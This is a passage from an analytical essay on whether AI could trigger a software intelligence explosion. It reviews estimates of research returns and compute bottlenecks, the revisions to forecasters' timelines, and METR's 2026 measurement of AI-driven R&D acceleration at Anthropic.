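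In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r by comparing software progress with the number of research papers published in the same field, and their central estimates were above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already argued that feedback from AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had studied computer chess and other fields in 2024. Tadepalli (2026) brought these figures together in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

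| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of these ranges include values on both sides of 1. Chess gives the lowest central value and has the best record of progress, because ratings show how strong programs were from year to year. For the other fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they assumed that software improved steadily.

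The number of papers is also a poor measure of research effort. Language models often use residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers and came largely from work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language would miss that work, but counting all papers on computer vision would include many that had nothing to do with language models.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They estimated that software efficiency grew by 1.1 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about threefold. Compute grew by 1.3 on the same scale and staff by 0.85. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research costs, so combined inputs grew by about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

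Both methods apply Jones's model far outside the conditions it was made for. In a national economy, the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas AI labour might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The model sets no limit on how much research can be done in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time.

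### Whether compute is a bottleneck

Experiments use compute, so if AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for compute. How much this would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra thought can make up for scarce compute, for example through better choice and design of experiments, but if it is below 1, extra thought can do so only up to a limit.

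Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the condition for an explosion in each case. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is still that λ is greater than β. If it is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts, because compute is fixed. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion on their own.

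The estimate of the elasticity, which measures how easily compute can replace labour, uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought more compute per employee. A stronger response to the change in price implies that compute can replace labour more easily. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which implies that compute would not be a bottleneck.

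They then allowed for the growth in the size of AI models. Testing an idea on a model close in size to the largest now takes far more compute than it did a few years ago, so each such experiment has become more expensive even though compute has become cheaper. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether researchers need to experiment on models close in size to the largest.

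The data are weakest on this point. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second estimate therefore comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Epoch AI later estimated, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

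Better software could let a company run more experiments, as well as more AI researchers, on the compute it already has. Both inputs to research would then grow together, which would ease the bottleneck as long as researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. The bottleneck would remain if they have to test ideas near the frontier, because the same advances also make frontier models effectively larger.

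*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues discuss similar research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, and illustrate it with an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough training compute to use it. In that case, a company with fixed compute could keep discovering better algorithms after its models had stopped improving.

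A bottleneck can also be too weak to prevent a fast takeoff. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes a standard formula with an elasticity of about 0.83 and assumes that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers join the work. Software progress then becomes about 30 times as fast, so ten years of progress would take four months. If the two inputs have equal weight, lowering the elasticity to 0.5 reduces the maximum speed-up from about 32-fold to twofold, even though economists would usually consider both elasticities low.

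Ho and Whitfill show that a moderate bottleneck lowers the estimates of r. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and compute accounts for two-thirds of research costs, each estimate falls to a third of its original value. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and their estimate for OpenAI falls from 0.96 to 0.32. All their central estimates are then below 1.

### Measuring the loop while people are still in it

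The models so far describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a condition that people could check before then. They follow an improvement through three steps of the loop and multiply the results. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the product is above 1.

They set the return to research effort at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, doubling training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. They had almost no evidence for how much each additional ECI point adds to research effort.

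They could still calculate how large this effect would need to be. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, which is roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if adopting the newer model had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain spread over 16 points puts the actual effect at only about 9 percent per point. That corresponds to a k of about 0.6, meaning a 1 percent improvement would eventually grow to a little over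 2 percent. They conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but was probably getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain figures. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Replacing Anthropic's fourfold figure with those gains lowers k to between 0.14 and 0.28. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year, not threefold. Unless research effort also grew faster than they assumed, the higher rate would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent per point. The same 9 percent would then exceed the threshold, and k would be about 1.2.

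The model could be shown to be wrong if a company held its compute and staff constant, measured gains well below the threshold and found that its progress kept accelerating. The company's accounts could provide another check. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies spend their money efficiently, the effect of capability on research depends on the share of the research budget that goes to running AI researchers. Under their range for the other quantity involved, that share would have to be at least half to reach the 15 percent threshold. They found no data on the share, but any AI company could calculate its own.

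Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, reached a more sceptical conclusion in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026. He calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a k between 0.1 and 0.2. That is close to the result of Cunningham and colleagues' formula with the lower of METR's figures. Naam expects AI to do research without human help eventually, but thinks diminishing returns would still prevent a runaway loop unless somebody made a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

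His estimate is easier to refute than a general claim about diminishing returns. With k at 0.2, feedback would turn a 1 percent improvement into only 1.25 percent, so AI's contribution to the overall pace of progress would be barely noticeable. Evidence that AI had caused most of a large and lasting acceleration would mean that the feedback was much stronger than he thought.

Naam's follow-up on the same blog, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is about λ, although it does not use the symbol. Naam compares models of self-improvement with experiments in which many AI agents work on a problem in parallel. Adding agents solves many problems faster, but on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. When extrapolated to a billion agents, the models that predict an explosion assume gains many times larger than the experiments suggest. He acknowledges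 that there are few experiments so far and that agents may become better at dividing up the work.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. They found that AI progress had accelerated but each unit of it had become more expensive, and they concluded from a fitted model that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. This is evidence that β is above zero, which nearly everyone who models the loop already assumes. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how β compares with λ, so rising costs are not enough to predict it without an estimate of how much AI labour would add.

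### Two requirements instead of one

Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. In Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

His model divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, so the model has two versions of r, and whether an explosion happens depends on the smaller one.

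Tadepalli measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46 percent of that growth to better software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculated that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could still do. This gives an r of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold.

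The result for efficiency was much closer. Drawing mainly on the falling price of running AI models at a fixed level of performance, he estimated that efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio, r, is 1.07.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data about past AI development. The efficiency estimate affected the result far more than any other input. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

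Tadepalli's model clearly rules out an explosion if efficiency grows more slowly than research effort, however capable AI becomes. But published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and the result also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff. If we use Ho and Whitfill's combined figure for staff and compute, which grew by 1.15 a year, his r for efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.8.

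He acknowledges the larger omission, that the model leaves out compute for experiments. He describes the paper as a theory of what AI labour could contribute to an explosion, not a full account of the role of compute. In the model, AI also never takes over the last human tasks, so the model can't show what would happen after full automation.

### How long one round takes

In Jones's equation, better software produces better researchers immediately. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test the next system first. Ord calls the time one cycle of improvement takes the generation time. It might be seconds for an AI agent rewriting its own instructions, months for training a new model, and decades for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. The shortest cycles change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly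 unless the slower ones advance too.

In the worked example with r = 1.2, the first 36 doublings take about 13.7 years. The infinitely many that remain take less than a month each and must all fit into the last 15 months. If each round of the loop brings one doubling and takes at least a month, A would settle into doubling every month. Ord thinks a sequence like this is quite plausible: steady growth at human speed, acceleration as machines take over, steady growth at machine speed, and finally a levelling off.

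Even with a minimum generation time, progress could be fast enough to cause concern. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

His analysis also partly answers Chalmers's worry that the argument might work on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. Changing the scale can change whether growth is faster than exponential, but taking the logarithm of a measure doesn't change whether it approaches infinity at a finite date, because if one grows without limit, so does the other. However, some measures can go to infinity when the thing they are supposed to measure doesn't. An infinite METR time horizon, for example, would mean only that an AI system did tasks like those in the test with perfect reliability.

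Measuring r this year cannot prove that an explosion is under way or that one will never happen, because growth that is speeding up now may slow down later, and growth that is slowing down may speed up. Ord regards a value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as limited evidence against one. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times stopped falling while models improved by the same proportion in each round, the acceleration would stop, whatever r had been before.

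### Experiments that could narrow the range

All the estimates of r come from observing what companies and researchers happened to do. When a company hires more researchers, it usually buys more chips as well, so its records don't show what extra researchers would have achieved with the same chips. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data and would now learn more from experiments.

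They propose allocating compute budgets to researchers at random and comparing how much each group improves the software. If groups with little compute improved it nearly as much as groups with plenty, it would be hard to argue that compute is a serious bottleneck. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

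Another experiment would train models on different combinations of old and new algorithms and old and new data. If most software progress came from better data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely. However, they note that AI can also filter and check data and create new training exercises, which complicates this conclusion.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both research labour and compute at random across teams. They propose using AI agents as the labour, because human researchers would be expensive. The cheapest version is a survey that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They would also like a randomised trial in which some researchers use a more capable AI model than others, to measure the value of each extra point of capability, which is currently the weakest number in their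 calculation.

A reader of Ho and Whitfill's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that such experiments were the right approach and would prefer to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as needing large amounts of data or struggling to learn on the job. Such studies could show when AI might be able to run the loop alone, but not how fast the loop would then go.

Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything either. Testing whether an algorithm works at the largest scale takes as much compute as one of the largest training runs, which only a few organisations can afford. Most of those are AI companies, which also hold the unpublished research spending figures that the models need.

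## Whether forecasts of takeoff are checked and revised

In the last step of Sumpter's loop, a scientist changes a model because it doesn't fit the data. In 2013 few defenders of the intelligence explosion had made forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong, so they had little to revise. From 2021 onwards several of them published probabilities and dates, so readers can now check how they responded when events differed from their forecasts.

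### The dates of the AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, has kept an unusually detailed record of its forecasts. In April 2025 it released the scenario *AI 2027*, in which coding agents speed up AI research until a company has superintelligence in late 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that they knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

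The AI 2027 team did not expect events to follow the scenario's schedule. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by another member of the team. They kept the scenario in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely single year. Other members had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

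A forecast's most likely year and its median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 15 percent, 2029 and 2030 10 percent each, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50 percent until 2030. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the 2030s "rather than 2027". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that such articles had compared an old most likely year with a new model's output, and had mistaken Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's. But both men's medians had moved later, so the articles were right about the direction of the change.

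The group forecasts dates for several milestones, and only different dates for the same milestone can show that it changed its mind. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. By AGI the group means AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of intellectual work.

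| Milestone | Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
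| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 for several reasons. In the spring, Kokotajlo had said that if the length of tasks AI could complete was already growing faster, this would be clear by the summer and he would move his dates earlier. By August he had instead moved his AGI median later, to the end of 2029. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, and a reader of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) commented that such an incremental release had lengthened many people's timelines. Lifland moved his own date after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it again after seeing early results from the group's new model, which was published at the end of December.

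Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports a February self-assessment in which the group calculated that AI was progressing at about two-thirds of the pace in the scenario. The group's next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), nevertheless brought the dates forward. Its main evidence is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. New models had kept to the fast recent trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80 percent reliability, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that reduction brings the forecast forward by a little over six months. A good part of the revision therefore came from his impression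 of one model, which is harder for an outsider to check than a doubling time.

By August the group thought that nobody could say what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift method can be done by hand. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He guessed that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20, a gain of 19. If the gain doubles every five months, it will reach 19 after 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

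Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as something like a lower bound on current uplift. Starting from that figure makes the forecast date nearly two years later. He was struck that all three methods "independently" gave him much the same date, but he had chosen the settings for all of them. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the settings.

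They also graded the scenario again, and now estimate that events are moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. The scenario had Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the measured gap was about four months. It had also predicted that China would by now have consolidated its AI projects, which apparently had not happened. The biggest numerical miss was a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI. The group counted this as an error but wondered whether it should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than the survey implied. They may well be right, but people rarely question their choice of measure when a prediction succeeds. They had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, so the new percentage is not fully comparable with February's.

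### The November surprise

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They took METR's figures to mean that AI's contribution was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave AGI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

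Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, reported almost correctly that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this a probability of about 4 percent. The group's forecast, published less than three months earlier, gave a probability of less than 4 percent that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 because of AI. That figure came from running the group's model with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive of the three forecasters'.

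A miss this large should lower confidence in the model. If a rival model had given the same speed-up a 20 percent chance, the observation would favour the rival by more than five to one. The group looked for faults in its model but reached no firm conclusions. It kept the model and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is the correct Bayesian update if the model is sound, but the model had made the result so improbable that the result is also a reason to doubt the model. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast of 2027 did not depend entirely on this model.

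Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research was also surprised. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. These forecasts are the best answer in the record to the charge of being "not revisable against data". They were numerical predictions about the feedback loop itself, made before the measurement, and the measurement could have come out low. If METR had found that AI was contributing almost nothing, anyone expecting a fast takeoff soon would have had to explain why.

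But their error was in a comfortable direction, since people who already expect an explosion can easily revise towards one. This episode doesn't show how they would have treated a low number. More reassuringly, they moved their dates later in 2025 when progress disappointed them. Outsiders also have trouble checking the November revision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors.

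### A gold medal in mathematics

Yudkowsky has also attached a probability to a forecast that could be checked. In November 2021 he was arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a smoother takeoff, and the two looked for a question on which their views would differ early enough to matter. They chose whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8 percent and quoted Yudkowsky as standing by "a >16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

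Christiano said in advance how much the result should count. A gold would be twice as probable on Yudkowsky's figure as on his own, which is a Bayes factor of 2. Somebody who had trusted the two equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Without a gold, the factor would be 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. He also wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. This is close to what Popper wanted, because Christiano named the observation and the revision before he knew the outcome.

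In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their systems had reached a gold-medal score at the International Math Olympiad. People argued over the terms, partly because Yudkowsky had specified the end of 2025 and Christiano an AI built before the contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the matter by his own definition. One commenter on his post thought the result did not yet meet the formal conditions but came "pretty close" to a win for Yudkowsky.

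Yudkowsky deserves only the modest credit that Christiano offered him. He put the probability at 16 percent, so he too expected the event not to happen. Both men underestimated AI, Christiano by more. Christiano said that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable not to update much. Several commenters pointed out that in a lucky year a program could score enough points on problems that are easy for machines.

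The forecast tested how fast AI would get better at mathematics, which has little to do with whether AI's improvements to AI compound. Either a steady trend driven by human researchers and larger computers or the early stages of an intelligence explosion could produce a gold medal by 2025. A gold medal also did not turn out to mean general ability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had once asked Grant Sanderson, who makes films about mathematics, whether an AI that could win one would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and three years later, in the interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel agreed that Sanderson had been right.

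The two men also searched for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, so that Yudkowsky could risk a bold prediction. Christiano reported that they could not find "any clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days". He had offered odds on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 percent before 2045, to which he gave a 25 percent chance, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. This lends support to Sumpter's objection, since two people who knew the subject well and disagreed about the shape of takeoff could not find an early observation that would distinguish their views. Christiano did not think worldviews usually get falsified, "so much as modestly undermined".

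### Who was right in 2008

The older debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson is harder to score, because they almost never gave a probability that something would happen by a particular date. People can only compare what happened with the scenarios the two men had in mind.

Hanson's expectations about competition look better. He expected AI progress to need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he doubted that one project could leave everyone else behind. By 2026 several large companies were competing closely, and Chinese developers were only months behind the American leaders. But Hanson also thought that software copies of human brains would probably arrive before any other kind of AI. Nobody has come near to making one, and language models have not needed brain scans. Yudkowsky's claim that AI could become powerful without retracing the economy's slow path has therefore held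 up better than Hanson's expectations about the technology.

A judgment made in 2023, for example, is now out of date on one point, because AI has since begun to speed up its own development. The feedback loop is therefore no longer just hypothetical, though a doubled pace at one company is very far from Yudkowsky's single system that overtakes the world. In October 2026 Shapira, in *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, used the heading "A foom in slow motion" for part of a conversation about AI's progress. If that is what is happening, Hanson was closer to right about the speed and Yudkowsky about the mechanism, but their disagreement about how it ends is still unresolved.

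### Changes of mind in November 2026

In 2022, Christiano gave transformative AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2040. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that he now gives superintelligence roughly a one in three chance of arriving within a year if companies do not slow down. Superintelligence would surely count as transformative, so he now gives a higher probability for one year than he did for nearly two decades. He cites AI's recent performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and recent reports from METR and Anthropic. He says he is happy with many of his old predictions but that AI has moved "way faster" than he anticipated.

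Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* reports that Patel said in an essay of 13 November that AI might be only months, and at most a couple of years, from matching the best humans at AI research. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his prediction that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. These are different milestones, so we can't measure how far he moved by comparing the dates. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which is strong evidence about what AI can do but weaker evidence about how quickly it can improve itself.

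Ege Erdil of Mechanize expects a longer wait than Lifland does. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* helps explain why people like Erdil can see the same results and keep their later dates. They may expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast but think the scores are a poorer guide to what AI can do in practice. If so, a new benchmark record gives Lifland a reason to revise his forecast but gives Erdil almost none. That difference is legitimate, provided each of them can name something else that would change his mind.

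Zvi thinks some people have now overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and says many of the November revisions look like late corrections by people who should have revised earlier. Lifland's median for that milestone moved by about three years in under three months. His August forecast was badly off if METR's figures are right, but his November forecast may be badly off if those figures turn out to be too high.

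Some sceptics' forecasts have also failed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how a team at Wharton, a business school, tried to fit curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026. The team predicted that the trend would probably flatten, but the next model released was well above their curve. Their forecast could at least be checked because they specified where the curve would bend, unlike the bare claim that all exponential growth must end.

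### Moving a date and risking the theory

A critic can accept this whole record and still be unsatisfied, because forecasters have changed the date of the explosion many times without testing the claim that there will be one. The AI Futures Project says it believed in April 2025, and still believes, that superintelligence "will eventually be built and might be built soon". No observation in 2025 or 2026 could have contradicted that. The method Kokotajlo uses to learn from *AI 2027* has a similar weakness. He checks whether events are roughly following the scenario and, if so, estimates how fast. A late event then becomes evidence that events are moving at 75 percent of the scenario's speed. He allows that events could go in another direction entirely, but he has not said how many misses would show that they had.

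Henry Farrell, a political scientist, goes further in Programmable Mutter's *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*. He thinks stories like *AI 2027* interpret the present in terms of a future that their authors have assumed, and that nobody can predict AI, even with hedges, the way we predict well-understood phenomena. Many of *AI 2027*'s near-term predictions were specific enough to check and were graded roughly right, which is evidence against the second claim. The grading is weaker evidence against the first, because the scenario's most unusual events come later, and a forecaster who extended current trends and did not believe in an explosion might have done equally well up to 2026.

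The choice of measure can also determine whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project calculates from METR's report that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario with data on the work that AI does inside OpenAI. The length of real tasks that AI completed with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied, and the gap was widening. Both findings could be true because they concern different companies and quantities, but a forecaster who had named one measure in advance would now have a clear result.

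Some older forecasts can be checked on their inputs as well as their dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI might need and how quickly the industry was acquiring it, and arrived at dates centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts how later writers could compare each of her inputs with data from the following five years. Her general approach held up well, but her date now looks about twenty years too late. In 2023 Tom Davidson added self-improvement to the model, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. This shows the effect of the disputed assumption separately, so a reader who rejects it can see the forecast without it.

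The AI Futures Project has sometimes revised its view of takeoff as well as its dates. In August it changed its model to include the time needed to train a new system before a software improvement becomes useful, and very fast takeoffs became less likely in the model. This weakened the part of the argument that critics care about, although the project made the change because it noticed an omission in its own reasoning, not because of new data.

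Few forecasters have named results that would count against them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* spelled out what it would mean for Anthropic's forecast of extremely capable AI by early 2027 to be false, and expected events to clearly falsify it by the middle of that year. That would refute the date but leave open whether AI can set off an intelligence explosion later. On the other side, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that AI will affect society much as earlier technologies have, "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He names the kind of event that would overturn his view, but not how large it would have to be.

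In *AI #194*, Zvi writes that if 2027 passes without upheaval, people who took the possibility seriously should lose some credibility, but critics should not treat them as discredited. How much they should lose depends on the probabilities they gave. Suppose one person gives AGI a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028 and a sceptic gives it 5 percent. If it doesn't arrive, the first person gave that outcome 35 percent and the sceptic gave it 95 percent, a Bayes factor of 2.7 in the sceptic's favour. An observer who trusted them equally at the start should lower their trust in the first person from 50 percent to about 27 percent. If AGI does arrive, the factor is 13 in the other direction. Zvi is right that one uneventful year would not settle the matter, but forecasters at the top of the AI Futures Project's range would have no excuse for not revising their views.

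A test of the growth claim has to measure time from an event, whatever year that event occurs in. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, thinks it quite unlikely that five years or more would pass between an automated coder and AGI, once AI also speeds up hardware research. If companies have an automated coder in 2028 and still don't have AGI in 2034, he will have been wrong about takeoff, even if he was right about when the coder would arrive. In the November forecasts, a superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027 and AGI has a substantial chance of following by the end of that year, which implies a much shorter wait. If a superhuman AI researcher worked for several years without producing AGI, that would be very hard to reconcile with those forecasts. Nobody can run that test until such a system exists, and the forecasters themselves think there may be little time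 left by then to use the result.

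## What has been measured inside AI companies

In 2013, AI contributed too little to AI research for anyone to measure its effect. By 2026 the effect was large enough to look for, but most of the evidence was inside a few companies, which use their best models before releasing them and keep their research records secret. The most detailed outside study of such records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from the company's own use of AI. The second question is a practical version of the one Häggström and Yudkowsky asked about k.

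### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR also did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

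The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the company had made about as much progress on this index as in the previous two years.

Each doubling of compute or software efficiency adds roughly the same number of points to this index, so a straight line already means that compute or efficiency is growing exponentially. METR found that the line had become about twice as steep. A self-sustaining feedback loop would keep making it steeper.

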